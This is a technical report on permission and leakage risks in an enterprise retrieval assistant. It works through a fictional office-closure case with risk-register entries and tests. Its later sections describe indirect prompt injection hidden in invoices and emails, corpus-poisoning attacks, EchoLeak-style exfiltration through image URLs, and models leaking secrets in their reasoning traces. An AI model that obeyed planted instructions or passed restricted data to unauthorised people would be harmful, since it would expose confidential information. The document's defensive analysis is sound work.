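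Labels can also follow text from one file to another. According to *Copilot Created the Document* (Kusenberg, 2026), files that Copilot creates have inherited the highest label in the data it used since July 2026. If Copilot had drafted D7 from the closure plan, the minutes would have carried the plan's label. The label does not carry over when a person copies two sentences by hand. Inheritance can also restrict harmless text, since one quoted sentence makes the note about the boiler highly confidential too.

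Limiting broad questions takes fewer resources. The assistant can cap the number of rewritten searches, or ask the engineer what she wants to know about Leeds. Ahmed recommends asking for clarification when a request is ambiguous, but insists that the system check permissions before showing any options. Otherwise, a question such as "Do you mean the holiday or the closure?" might reveal the closure to her.

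In Ahmed's test of 21 questions, an assistant with separate stages for permission, clarification and refusal committed no access violations, while one that ran every query directly committed seven. Both received a ready-made interpretation of each question, so the test does not measure how often an assistant would misread a vague question.

Such limits also annoy people with good reasons to be vague, such as a new starter who doesn't yet know what to ask. They don't stop a curious employee who asks, "Is Leeds closing?", because that question is specific and still returns D7. A cap on searches is worth having because it makes accidental discovery less likely, but it doesn't justify postponing the permission review.

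### Entries B1 to B3

An ordinary canary test would fail the system for returning a document that its ACL allows, so the test for B1 has to examine the process for finding such documents.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | B1, Vague question surfaces an overshared document |
| Preconditions | The index follows the permissions in the document store, and some documents there have more readers than their owners intend |
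| Actor and permissions | An engineer who may read D1, D2, D6 and, by mistake, D7. She cannot write to the index and sees only her own answers. She needs no skill and no hostile intent |
| Trigger | She asks, "Anything I should know about Leeds?" |
| Path through the pipeline | The minute-taker saves D7 in a folder open to all staff (point of failure); the index copies that permission; the filter correctly admits D7; D7 ranks first and enters the context; the model leads with the closure |
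| Harm | Staff in Leeds learn of the closure before the company has decided how to tell them |
| Controls | Prevent: review widely shared folders before launch and every quarter, and make new folders private by default. Limit: keep high-risk sites out of the index until their owners have reviewed them, and cap rewritten searches. Detect: use restricted chunks as queries against everything that all staff can read |
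| Test | Create a restricted dummy document and an all-staff dummy document that quotes it. Run the detection search and fail if it does not report the pair. Then ask 20 vague questions from an ordinary account and have the owner of each retrieved document confirm who should read it. Fail if any owner did not intend all staff to have access |
| Evidence | Reasoning from the design, supported by Microsoft's guidance and by Bargury's account of unnamed cases. There is no reliable estimate of frequency |
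| Owner | The team that owns the overshared folder, here facilities |
| Review date | 1 June 2027, or earlier if the company adds a new site to the index |

B2 covers systems that rely on the question's wording to protect documents. It does not apply to D3 if a working ACL filter is applied to chunks. The filter can't prevent the flat question from retrieving D7, a case that belongs under B1. It also can't prevent the system from inferring the closure from several properly shared documents, a case that belongs in group C.

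| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | B2, Restricted subject requested without its name |
| Preconditions | A word list or language model decides from the question whether the asker may have the answer, and the system does not check permission for each chunk |
| Actor and permissions | An engineer who may read D1, D2 and D6, cannot write to the index, and sees only her own answers. She may not know that the subject is restricted |
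| Trigger | She asks, "Should I sign a two-year lease on a flat near the Leeds office?" |
| Path through the pipeline | The filter classes the question as harmless (point of failure); the search returns D3; D3 enters the context; the model advises her not to sign and explains why |
| Harm | The engineer learns of the closure and may tell her colleagues |
| Controls | Prevent: check every chunk against its ACL, whatever the question says. Limit: let a learned filter remove permitted chunks but never admit forbidden ones. Detect: compare the chunks in each context with the asker's permissions |
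| Test | Put a canary in a dummy document that only executives may read. Write 20 questions that name its subject and 20 that need it without naming it. Confirm from an executive's account that each question retrieves the chunk. Ask each question 10 times from an engineer's account. Fail if the chunk reaches the context once, and record the two sets separately |
| Evidence | Experiments on neighbouring tasks: Byun and colleagues on unnamed projects, Lorenzo and colleagues on roles, and Klisura and colleagues on database rules |
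| Owner | The team that develops the assistant |
| Review date | 1 June 2027, or earlier if the team changes the filter's model or its instructions |

In B3, the filter does check each chunk, but it treats a missing label as permission.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | B3, Unlabelled chunk treated as open |
| Preconditions | The system relies on labels to withhold text, and admits a chunk when the label is missing or the lookup fails |
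| Actor and permissions | The same engineer, with the same permissions |
| Trigger | She asks a question that closely matches an unlabelled chunk of D3 |
| Path through the pipeline | The software cuts D3 into three chunks and labels only the first; the filter finds no label on the second and admits it (point of failure); the chunk enters the context; the model answers from it |
| Harm | The engineer learns part of the closure plan. The company wrongly believes that its label protects the whole document |
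| Controls | Prevent: admit only chunks with a recognised label that permits the asker, and reject any document whose label did not reach every chunk. Limit: give low-risk folders a default label, so that staff have less reason to label carelessly. Detect: count unlabelled chunks daily and alert the owner when the number rises |
| Test | Index a restricted dummy document that is long enough for three chunks, with a different canary in each. Confirm that an executive's questions retrieve all three. Delete the label from one chunk and ask for its canary's topic from an engineer's account. Restore the label, make the label service unavailable and ask about all three. Fail if any canary reaches the context. Repeat for each file type and storage location |
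| Evidence | Two gaps in a deployed product: Copilot's label rule missed emails in two folders and files stored outside Microsoft's cloud. Neither is known to have shown one employee another's secrets |
| Owner | The team that runs the index |
| Review date | 1 June 2027, or earlier if the company adds a file type, a storage location or a new set of labels |

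## Harm from documents the user may read

The harms in group B involve a faulty permission, label or filter that somebody could correct. In group C, the permissions correctly allow the asker to read every chunk that the search returns, and each document's owner is happy with that. The harm comes from what the model concludes, how it answers or who receives the answer.

### Three notices and one conclusion

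Suppose facilities has corrected the permission on D7, the minutes that quoted the closure plan, and the permission filter works. The company has also published three notices for all staff:

- D8, a list of office leases, gives March as the end of the Leeds lease.
- D9, the vacancies page, announces that HR has paused hiring in Leeds.
- D10, a desk notice, announces that facilities is reassigning desks in Leeds.

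An engineer asks the question from B2, "Should I sign a two-year lease on a flat near the Leeds office?" The filter excludes D3, the closure plan, and the model receives the three notices. The model advises her to wait because the notices together suggest that the company is leaving Leeds.

Bayes' rule shows how three weak clues can support a strong conclusion. Each fact has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the fact is if the office is closing than if it isn't. The model's odds after reading all three are:

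odds after = odds before × ratio(D8) × ratio(D9) × ratio(D10)

With invented figures, suppose that 1 office in 20 closes in a given year and that the ratios are 2, 4 and 3.

| Notices in the context | Odds that Leeds is closing | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| D8 only | 2 to 19 | 10% |
| D9 only | 4 to 19 | 17% |
| D10 only | 3 to 19 | 14% |
| D9 and D10, the most revealing pair | 12 to 19 | 39% |
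| All three | 24 to 19 | 56% |

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the facts have no other common cause. A budget freeze could explain both the paused vacancies and the desk moves, which would make the true probability lower. A model's advice can follow the same logic even though the model doesn't do this calculation explicitly.

The answer contains no text from D3, so a canary in D3 would not reveal the problem. The model may also get the details wrong. It would probably guess that the office closes in March, when the lease ends, but D3 gives June because the landlord agreed to a short extension.

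Nothing has leaked in this case, since any employee could read the notices and draw the same conclusion, so it is less serious than a missing filter. But few employees would read a lease list, a vacancies page and a desk notice together, whereas the assistant does so whenever a question requires it. Staff may also mistake its guess for inside knowledge. On the figures above, the guess is wrong 44 per cent of the time, and a false rumour of closure also does harm.

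### An old problem in databases

Database designers faced this problem long before language models existed. They call it inference when someone works out a restricted fact from permitted ones, and aggregation when a collection is more sensitive than any item in it. For instance, a list of every desk move shows which offices the company is emptying, even though a single move reveals little.

Suppose a payroll database gives only totals for groups. Someone asks for the total pay of the 40 people in Leeds and gets £1,600,000, then asks for the total without the office manager and gets £1,545,000. The difference, £55,000, is the manager's pay. Tracker attacks build on this kind of subtraction, using queries that each look safe.

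*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) compares these attacks with the way assistants combine, for example, a company's records, support tickets, messages and code changes. In both cases, combining information that a user is authorised to see can reveal information that they are not. The usual defences do not transfer directly to assistants. One defence, query auditing, refuses a question if its answer, together with earlier answers, would isolate one person. Software can calculate this for payroll totals, but it cannot calculate whether three notices imply a closure. The other defence adds random noise to the answers, which can leave a total useful if it is wrong by a few hundred pounds, but makes a lease date false if it is wrong by a few months.

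### Why ACLs cannot express the rule

The permission filter checks each document's ACL separately, so if the engineer may read D8, D9 and D10 one at a time, it also lets her have all three at once. The company wants to let her read any two but not all three, and no choice of ACLs does that. It can block the set only by removing her from at least one of the three ACLs, which also stops her from reading that document alone.

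The company could write a separate rule about sets of documents, such as never putting these three notices in one context. Someone would have to think of each combination in advance, and an index of 10,000 documents contains about 167 billion sets of three. A fourth notice, perhaps about the canteen contract, could also replace any of the three. The engineer could also collect the facts over several questions, which would need testing.

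C1 is therefore emergent, because every part of the system follows its rules and no rule about a single document would help without hiding something staff need. In a plain policy gap, by contrast, the company already holds the information that would prevent the harm but has not configured the software to use it. The distinction affects the choice of control, since code can close a policy gap completely but a company can usually only make an emergent failure rarer.

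### How often do models make such inferences?

There is little direct evidence. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, calls the problem aggregation inference and argues that it arises in normal use, without an attacker. The paper describes two experiments by other researchers. In one, an attack split a request into harmless-looking steps that together broke a company's policy. It succeeded in about 10 of 14 enterprise scenarios (71 per cent), but combining identifying details was only one of its four methods. In the other, AI agents with web search linked anonymised interviews to particular people, although each search looked innocent.

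The interview experiment is closer to the Leeds engineer's case because its agents reached a protected fact by combining sources. But they had access to the whole web and were looking for a name, while she has a few company notices and wants advice about a flat. Neither experiment therefore gives a rate for her case.

Research on RAG security has mostly focused on other threats. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 152 papers, and its overview of threats covers poisoned data, indirect attacks, the recovery of text from embeddings, adversarial inputs and membership inference, but not the risk of combining facts the user is permitted to read. This is probably because tests for that risk are hard to score. A researcher can search an answer for a stolen sentence, but must judge whether an answer like "I would wait before signing" discloses a closure.

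Current models have little difficulty connecting three notices about one office, so a company should assume that its assistant can do it. With an afternoon's work, the company can measure how often the assistant does.

### Keeping a conclusion from staff

Withholding more documents gives only limited protection. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), a study of what people think of inferences about themselves, concludes that limiting a model's inputs cannot fully control what it infers from the rest. Hiding D9 would reduce the probability in the example from 56 to 24 per cent, but staff would no longer know that hiring had stopped.

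A second model could compare each answer with the restricted documents and block any that came too close, but a blocked answer can itself reveal what those documents say. If the assistant refuses to discuss whether Leeds will close but reports no sign of a closure in Manchester, the refusal confirms the plan to close Leeds. The checking model would also need access to D3, which adds another place where the text could leak.

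The assistant is safer if it declines to predict closures and redundancies for any office, whether or not a plan exists. It can still list the notices and let the engineer draw her own conclusion. This instruction makes the assistant slightly less useful, and the model will sometimes fail to follow it.

The most useful control is a test before the executives start a confidential project, in which someone who knows the plan asks an ordinary employee's assistant about Leeds. If the answer predicts the closure, the company can postpone the desk notice or bring the announcement forward. The test covers only the questions that someone thinks to ask, but people who know the secret are well placed to think of them.

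### When the answer goes to someone else

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* separates three concerns about inferences: they may be wrong, they may be right and expose something, or they may be right and acceptable until they reach a different setting. For the third, the study suggests approval for each recipient and purpose. That concern also applies to text that an assistant retrieves for one person and sends to another.

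Suppose an engineer emails an executive to ask whether Leeds should renew its coffee machine contract for two years, and the executive tells the assistant to draft a reply. The search runs with the executive's permissions, so it correctly returns D3. The executive is busy and sends the assistant's draft, which reads, "I'd avoid a two-year contract, as we won't need the machine after June."

Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper from Microsoft, propose a rule for this. The system must check the permissions of everyone involved in the exchange before the model receives any retrieved text. If P is the set of participants, the system may use document d only if:

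P ⊆ ACL(d)

This applies the earlier rule about who may read a combined context in reverse, starting with the readers and finding the documents that are safe for them. P includes anyone copied in on an email, or everyone who can open a shared document.

Bhatt and colleagues developed the rule in response to an attack in which the sender hides an instruction in an email. The assistant's reply then contains a disguised confidential fact, which a person reviewing the draft may not notice before approving it. Planted instructions belong to group D, but confidential facts can leak by the same path without one, as in the coffee machine email. The rule works in both cases because D3 never enters the context, whatever the email contains.

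C2 is a policy gap. The company has a list of who will receive the email and a list of who may read D3, so the software only has to compare them.

### What the rule costs

Each extra participant can only shrink the set of usable documents. Among the original six, the assistant could draw on:

| Participants | Documents the assistant may use |
|---|---|
| Executive alone | All six |
| Executive and finance officer | D1, D2, D4, D6 |
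| Executive, finance officer and HR officer | D1, D2, D6 |
| Executive and engineer | D1, D2, D6 |
| Executive and the Leeds landlord | None |

The rule is strict. In the last row, the landlord wrote the invoice in D4, but he isn't on its ACL, so the assistant could not use D4 to answer his question about his own bill. An ACL lists who may open a file, which is a poor guide to what an outsider already knows or needs to know.

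Bhatt and colleagues allow an exception if the user reviews the draft before it goes out. The system may then ask for explicit consent to use a document that the recipient can't read. If the assistant sends messages by itself, the system must leave the document out. The system should ask before the model reads the document, and should name it, because the finished draft may not show which documents it used.

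Consent suits a person's own mailbox better than company files, because the executive may be allowed to read D3 but not to announce its contents. The company should remove the option of consent for the most sensitive documents. It should also keep consent requests rare, because people who see them many times a day will start to approve them without reading.

A shared document's audience can grow after the assistant checks permissions. Suppose two executives use the assistant to draft a page that draws on a confidential plan they are both allowed to read, and later open the page to all staff. The permission check was correct when it ran, but the page now reveals the plan to people who aren't allowed to read it. A second check when the page is shared would catch this if the system had recorded which sources the text came from.

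Microsoft has deployed a version of the principle in Copilot Tuning, which fine-tunes models on a company's documents. A person may use a model only if she may read every document in its training data, so the company has to choose between a model that many people can use and one trained on many documents. Bhatt and colleagues look for a group of people and a set of documents such that everyone in the group may read every document in the set, with as many pairs of reader and document as possible. Finding the largest such combination for certain is computationally hard, so they start from existing ACLs and expand each group.

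The company has four roles and six documents. Giving all four roles D1, D2 and D6 (the onboarding guide, a holiday notice and the travel policy) makes 12 role-document pairs. Giving HR and executives the four documents they share makes 8, and giving executives alone all six makes 6. The largest choice is therefore a model for everyone trained on only those first three documents, which is safe but not useful enough for anyone to pay for.

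This deployment involves training rather than retrieval, so it does not establish how well the rule works in a RAG assistant. Mistakes should be easier to correct in retrieval, because the system can choose new documents for each message.

### Can the model judge what to pass on?

The alternative to a fixed rule is to let the model decide what to share. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 125 simulated office tasks in which an assistant had to retrieve material for one person and write to another. A task normally included four pieces of information the recipient needed and four the assistant should have withheld.

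The test is based on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on five things: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. For example, the landlord may properly send the lease invoice to finance, but the same invoice in an engineer's inbox breaks the company's norms.

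The nine models leaked at least one sensitive item in 15.8 to 50.9 per cent of tasks. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate, but it also passed on only 53 per cent of the information the recipient needed. Messages to superiors leaked more than messages to subordinates, and internal messages generally leaked more than messages to outsiders.

Ordinary requests made things worse. When users told GPT-5 to be thorough, leaks rose substantially, and when they listed useful sources without checking them for secrets, the share of tasks with a leak nearly doubled. More reasoning helped only slightly. Fu and colleagues also tried two instructions:

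| GPT-5 | Tasks with a leak | Needed information passed on |
|---|---|---|
| No extra instruction | 27.8% | 93.0% |
| Told to withhold sensitive information | 21.3% | 81.0% |
| Told to consider the sender, the recipient and each item | 22.1% | 84.9% |

The models date from 2025 or earlier and the tasks are artificial, so the rates are weak evidence about an assistant built today. The comparison with Bhatt and colleagues' strict rule is more likely to remain valid. In the simulation, all the information comes from the sender's private files, which the recipient has no right to open. The rule would therefore stop every leak, but it would also block all the information the recipient needed unless the sender consented. Relying on the assistant's discretion allows leaks, so a workable assistant applies the rule by default and asks a person about exceptions.

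### Privacy Conductor

Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Conductor*, try to get contextual integrity without the model's discretion. A person or institution with authority writes the policy in advance, and a fixed program, the gate, applies it before the model receives a document. In their example, a medical clinic, the gate asks:

1. Does the person have a role that is valid in this setting? A doctor who is acting as an administrator loses a doctor's access.
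2. Is that role on the document's list of permitted roles?
3. If the document holds sensitive information about someone, has the clinic assigned the person to that patient or employee?

The gate permits access only if every check succeeds. It never reads the question, so rewording a request cannot change the decision.

Thornton and colleagues labelled 105 artificial documents and had 24 simulated people request each one. The gate matched the policy in all 2,520 decisions, permitting 259 requests and refusing 2,261. Any correct program would do this, so the result confirms only that the code works. They then ran a more informative test, replacing their own labels with ones written by six language models, one of them in two configurations.

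| With labels written by a model | Range across seven configurations |
|---|---|
| Documents with the right sensitivity category | 78–86% |
| Documents with exactly the right list of roles | 23–80% |
| Forbidden requests that the gate allowed, of 2,261 | 9–64 |
| Permitted requests that the gate refused, of 259 | 26–100 |
| Decisions that changed when the model labelled the documents five times, of 2,520 | 13–124 |

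The models were fairly good at recognising what a document contained and much worse at deciding who should have it. Thornton and colleagues explain that a document's text alone does not determine who should have it, as with D7's sentence about the closure. Taking a majority vote over five attempts did not reliably help.

The 23 per cent figure makes GPT-5.4's labels look worse than they were, because the measure requires an exact match and one missing role counts as a failure. Its labels caused the fewest wrongful disclosures (9) and the most wrongful refusals (100). The standard was also one person's labels, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable disagreements. The changes between attempts are harder to excuse because they do not depend on that standard.

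A second test used 214 disclosures from court cases about HIPAA, the American law on medical privacy. The best model agreed with the courts on 87.8 per cent of them, but it allowed 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibited, which were the cases that mattered most.

The sensible lesson for the Leeds company is to let a model suggest a document's category and have a person approve its readers. The gate would not solve C1, because it judges documents one at a time and would admit all three notices. It checks only the person who makes the request, so to solve C2 the company would have to run it again for each recipient.

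### Disclosure in reasoning traces

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning trace can contain information that the answer leaves out, and some products show the user the trace or a summary of it.

Sam, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information*, wrote 500 scenarios that each gave a model a secret, a password and an instruction to reveal the secret only to users who supplied the password. When users made a plain request without the password, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused correctly every time, but the summaries of its reasoning often disclosed the password. In one example, the summary repeated both the secret and the password while explaining why the model could reveal neither. Qwen-3 models did the same in their full reasoning traces.

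Sam and colleagues put the secret in the model's instructions, not in a retrieved document, and the models they used are now old. The mechanism should still apply to retrieved text, because that text sits in the same context and a model that reasons about whether to mention a fact is likely to write the fact down. The executive's assistant might reason that "the office closes in June, but the engineer shouldn't know" and then give a harmless reply about the coffee machine. If the product attaches that reasoning to a shared conversation, the engineer can read it.

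The remedy is to treat the trace as another answer and apply the participant rule to everyone who can open it, including support staff who read logs. Hiding traces from users makes it harder for them to spot mistakes. A list of sources that the reader is allowed to open gives some of the same help without repeating the text. Keeping D3 out of the context protects both the trace and the answer.

### Conflicting documents and changes in tone

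In the remaining case nobody learns a secret. The retrieved text makes the assistant behave worse.

Suppose the travel policy, D6, gives staff 30 days to claim expenses, while the outdated onboarding guide, D1, still gives 60. An engineer asks how long she has. Similarity search ignores which document is newer or authoritative, so D1 may rank first. The model then answers 60, and she claims too late to be reimbursed. OWASP lists such contradictions among the risks of combining sources, along with a model relying on what it learned in training when the retrieved text is more recent.

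This too is a policy gap. HR can decide that D6 governs expenses and remove the number from D1. Until then, the system can add each document's date and owner to its chunks and have the model flag a disagreement instead of silently choosing one version. OWASP recommends reviewing the combined data, which is sensible but difficult in a large collection. Questions that staff often ask are a good place to start the review.

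Retrieval can make an assistant's tone colder even when no document contains an instruction to change it. In OWASP's scenario, a user feels overwhelmed by student debt. Before the developers add retrieval, the assistant acknowledges the stress and suggests repayment plans based on income. Afterwards, it gives factually correct but cold advice to pay quickly and cut unnecessary spending.

An engineer might write to her company's assistant that she can't afford the journey to Leeds any more. Under the travel policy, the company does not pay for commuting, and an assistant that has just read the policy may reply to her in the same style.

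OWASP's scenario is an illustration rather than an experiment. Mu and colleagues cite research suggesting that RAG can sometimes alter a model's security behaviour, so the effect may extend beyond how kind its answers are. A team can check whether retrieval makes its assistant less kind by asking it the same 20 questions with and without retrieval, then having reviewers choose the kinder answer in each pair. If retrieval made no difference, reviewers would choose the answer without it in 15 or more pairs only about 2 per cent of the time.

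Correcting the tone by telling the system to be warm can soften a refusal so much that the engineer believes she can claim her train fares. Reviewers should therefore check tone and accuracy in the same test.

### Entries C1 to C3

The test for C1 uses two invented offices, only one of which has a secret plan. The model should never see the plan, so its answers about the two offices should be similar. If the answers clearly differ, the plan is influencing them, and the team should look for a failure from group A or B.

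| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | C1, Permitted facts combined |
| Preconditions | The assistant can retrieve several documents for one answer, and the company has a secret that permitted documents hint at |
| Actor and permissions | An engineer who may read D1, D2, D6 and the notices D8 to D10. She cannot write to the index and sees only her own answers. She needs no skill and no hostile intent |
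| Trigger | She asks, "Should I sign a two-year lease on a flat near the Leeds office?" |
| Path through the pipeline | The filter correctly admits D8, D9 and D10; all three enter the context; the model infers the closure (point of failure) and advises her to wait |
| Harm | Staff in Leeds learn of the closure early, or believe a false rumour about it |
| Controls | Prevent: before a secret project starts, find the notices that would reveal it and postpone at least one. Limit: decline to predict closures and redundancies for every office alike. Detect: repeat a fixed set of questions from an ordinary account while the plan is secret |
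| Test | Publish the same three dummy notices for two invented offices, and write a restricted closure plan for one. Ask 20 questions about each office 10 times from an ordinary account. Fail if any answer predicts a closure. Investigate if the answers about the two offices differ clearly |
| Evidence | Reasoning from the design. Tallam describes two related experiments, neither of which tests an assistant limited to permitted company documents |
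| Owner | The team that owns the secret project |
| Review date | 1 June 2027, or earlier if a new secret project starts |

C2 applies to any assistant that drafts messages, edits shared pages or answers in a group conversation.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | C2, Answer reaches people without the asker's rights |
| Preconditions | The system retrieves with one person's permissions, and other people can read the answer or its reasoning trace |
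| Actor and permissions | An executive who may read all six original documents. The recipient is an engineer who may read D1, D2 and D6. Neither has hostile intent |
| Trigger | The executive asks for a draft reply to the engineer's question about a two-year contract |
| Path through the pipeline | The search correctly returns D3 for the executive; the system does not check the recipient (point of failure); D3 enters the context; the draft mentions June; the executive sends it |
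| Harm | The engineer learns of the closure from an executive's email, which makes it look official |
| Controls | Prevent: use only documents that every participant may read, and check again when someone shares the result. Limit: ask for consent by document name, and allow no exceptions for the most sensitive files. Detect: compare the sources of each sent message with its recipients' permissions |
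| Test | Put a canary in a dummy document that only executives may read. Confirm that an executive's private question retrieves it. From the same account, request a reply to an engineer on that topic. Fail if the chunk enters the context without consent, or if the canary appears in a trace the engineer can open. Repeat with a copied recipient, a shared page and a group chat |
| Evidence | Simulated office tasks by Fu and colleagues. Sam and colleagues support the risk from traces, using secrets in instructions |
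| Owner | The team that develops the assistant |
| Review date | 1 June 2027, or earlier if the assistant gains a new way to send or share text |

The owner of C3 needs help from the people who write the documents, because no setting in the assistant can determine which expenses deadline is correct.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | C3, Retrieved text changes how the model behaves |
| Preconditions | The index holds documents that disagree, or documents whose style does not suit the people who ask |
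| Actor and permissions | An engineer who may read D1, D2 and D6, cannot write to the index, and sees only her own answers |
| Trigger | She asks how long she has to claim expenses, or writes that she can't afford her journey to work |
| Path through the pipeline | The filter correctly admits D1 and D6; both enter the context; the model picks the outdated deadline or copies the policy's cold style (point of failure) |
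| Harm | The engineer loses money, or stops asking for help that the company offers |
| Controls | Prevent: name one authoritative document for each subject and remove copies of its rules from others. Limit: give the model each source's date and owner, and have it report disagreements. Detect: compare answers with and without retrieval after each large change to the index |
| Test | Index two dummy policies with different deadlines and mark one as current. Ask for the deadline 10 times. Fail if an answer gives the old deadline as correct. Then have reviewers compare 20 pairs of answers to personal questions, without knowing which used retrieval. Fail if they find the retrieved version colder in 15 or more pairs, or less accurate in any |
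| Evidence | An illustrative scenario and a general warning in OWASP LLM08:2025. There is no estimate of frequency |
| Owner | The team that develops the assistant |
| Review date | 1 June 2027, or earlier if the company changes the model or adds a large set of documents |

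## Documents written or altered by an attacker

The Leeds landlord's invoice, D4, is in the index, so he writes part of the input to the assistant's model. Group D covers people who write or alter a document to change what the assistant does, whereas everyone who wrote a document in groups A to C did so in good faith.

The group has two cases, D1 for planted instructions and D2 for planted false facts. The onboarding guide and the holiday notice have the same labels but are unrelated to these cases.

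### An instruction or a false fact

Suppose the closure plan, D3, records the most that the company would pay the landlord for repairs when it leaves. The landlord wants this figure, so he hides a line in his next invoice, D4, with an instruction to send the figure to a web address he controls. When an executive asks the assistant what leaving Leeds will cost, the search returns both D3 and D4, and the model treats the landlord's line as part of its instructions.

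In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions for the model in a document that the system retrieves. Microsoft (2025) lists it among the most widely used techniques in the AI vulnerabilities reported to the company. The instructions can be in a plain text file, or in a formatted document where white text on a white background hides them from human readers.

An attacker can also plant a false fact rather than an instruction. Suppose a thief breaks into the landlord's email account and sends an invoice with a new bank account number. When a finance officer asks the assistant where to pay the rent, it gives her the thief's account. The model has answered from the documents, as its designers intended. A filter that looks for commands will not catch the invoice, because it contains no instruction to the model.

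Researchers use the term "corpus poisoning" for planting either instructions or false facts. Thornton planted notes to lead graph searches into restricted files. These notes are neither instructions nor false facts, and the permission check in A4 stops them.

### Retrieval first, then influence

Planted text has to meet two conditions. The search must return it, and it must then change what the model writes. Chen, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Poisoning the Neighborhood*, measure the two separately and multiply them:

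attack success = share of questions that retrieve planted text × success rate once retrieved

Permission filters help with the first condition, but only for some sources. D4's ACL admits only finance and executives, so the landlord's line cannot reach an engineer's context. Email is different because the sender chooses the reader. A stranger's message arrives in the employee's own mailbox, which she is allowed to read, so it passes every permission check.

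The attacker's main difficulty is not knowing what people will ask. The landlord's invoice, for example, scored only 0.64 for the question about new starters. If the landlord attaches a page about reception arrangements for new arrivals, the system stores it as a separate chunk. That chunk scores 1 if its embedding matches the question's exactly, and an executive who asks about new starters in Leeds will then get the landlord's page first.

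An attacker can cover many subjects, in one long message or several short ones, so that some chunk is similar to whatever the victim asks. Ravia (2025) calls this RAG spraying in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*.

### PoisonedRAG and larger indexes

Most research on planted facts starts from *PoisonedRAG* (2025), by Zou, Geng and colleagues. They planted five texts per target question in collections of millions of texts, and the systems gave the attackers' chosen wrong answer about 90 per cent of the time.

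The attacker needs to know the question in advance. Chen and colleagues reran the attack with 40 or 60 planted documents and asked questions that the attacker had not seen. In a collection of 10,000 documents, 90.8 per cent of those questions still retrieved a planted document, but in a collection of 100,000 only 9.6 per cent did, because the planted documents had to outrank many more legitimate ones.

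The approximate index made the attack even harder, because an HNSW search may never reach the planted document. In a million-item collection, HNSW retrieved documents planted by Topic-FlipRAG, an attack on whole topics, 17.4 percentage points less often than exact search did, even for questions those documents targeted.

Chen and colleagues then designed an attack for this kind of index. The attacker knows the subject but not the questions, the models or the index settings. Most planted documents each cover a different part of the subject, and a few cover what those parts have in common. HNSW links similar documents, so a search that reaches one planted document tends to find others. Every planted document promotes the same product or method with the same claim, and the attack succeeds if the answer adopts the claim and recommends the product.

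| Attack, with 60 planted documents | Questions that retrieved one, 500,000 documents | Attack success | Questions that retrieved one, 2 million documents | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 5.4% | 0.46% | 0.6% | 0.05% |
| Topic-FlipRAG | 12.2% | 1.35% | 6.0% | 0.18% |
| Chen and colleagues | 89.6% | 42.7% | 74.0% | 31.3% |

Sixty documents in a collection of two million (0.003 per cent) gave an attack success rate of 26 per cent on questions from real users. In specialist collections, the rate ranged from 18 per cent for company filings to 42 per cent for texts on household and public safety.

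The top row is consistent with the original PoisonedRAG result. Chen and colleagues gave the older attack a new goal and tested it on questions it was not built for. When asked the questions the attack was designed to target, the system still retrieved a planted document every time. In a company, many of the questions that matter are easy to guess. A thief could guess "Which account do we pay the Leeds rent into?", for example, and would need to corrupt only that answer.

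The special linking structure also contributes less than the paper's title suggests. It added about 9 percentage points to retrieval in a narrow search, but less than 1 in a wide one. Most of the effect came from how thoroughly the planted documents covered the subject. A company therefore can't solve the problem by tuning its index, since a wider search retrieved slightly more planted documents overall.

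The experiment behind the table used Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. A newer model may be better at ignoring planted instructions, because it can learn not to follow instructions in an invoice. Better models will help less with false facts. If the only document about a bank account is a false invoice that looks like the others, the model has nothing to check it against.

### Defences and adaptive attackers

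Chen and colleagues tried five defences on their own attack, and none stopped it.

- Looking for documents that appear in unusually many search results caught no planted documents.
- RAGDefender, which clusters the retrieved documents and drops suspicious ones, removed less than a quarter of the planted documents when one of the five results was planted. It also removed more than 60 per cent of the honest ones.
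- Deleting text that a language model finds hard to predict would have cost about 512,000 honest documents to remove 20 of the 40 planted ones. In a separate test, 20 planted documents were enough to reach 61 per cent of questions.
- Rewording each question before the search left the average success rate at 34.5 per cent.
- Reordering the results with a second model lowered success in the largest collection from 29.5 to 26.7 per cent.

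These results probably overstate how well the defences work, because Chen and colleagues didn't adapt their attack to any of them. An adaptive attacker knows which defence is in use and changes the text until it gets through. Microsoft invited such attacks in a public contest, LLMail-Inject, in which more than 800 people submitted over 370,000 prompts against its email defences.

Repeated attempts defeat a filter that sounds excellent. If a filter catches 99 per cent of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 300 gets through is:

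1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Real attackers do better than this because they learn from each failure. They can also practise on their own copy of a commercial assistant, where the victim can't see their attempts. The best evidence that determined people get past deployed filters comes from four disclosures about Microsoft's Copilot assistants.

### Four ways into Copilot

EchoLeak became public on 11 June 2025, when Goldman (2025) reported it in Fortune as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent. A team at Aim Security sent an email to an employee whose company used Microsoft 365 Copilot. The employee didn't have to open it. Copilot retrieved the email when she asked about something else, followed the instructions inside it and put confidential text into the address of an image. Her browser then requested the image automatically, which sent the text to the attackers.

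Microsoft had a classifier to stop such emails, but it failed because the instructions read like a request to the human recipient. Ravia argues that the clearest warning sign, more than the wording, is that a message from outside the company made the model use data from inside it. He calls this an "LLM scope violation".

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack on the enterprise version of Copilot's search page. The attacker put instructions in a link to a genuine Microsoft address, and one click made Copilot carry them out as if the user had typed them. The attack needed no planted document and falls outside group D, because the false step happens at the question box, and no check on documents would have caught it. It is relevant here because the data left by a similar route. Microsoft rated it critical, although The Next Web notes a numerical score of only 6.5 out of 10, since the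 victim has to click.

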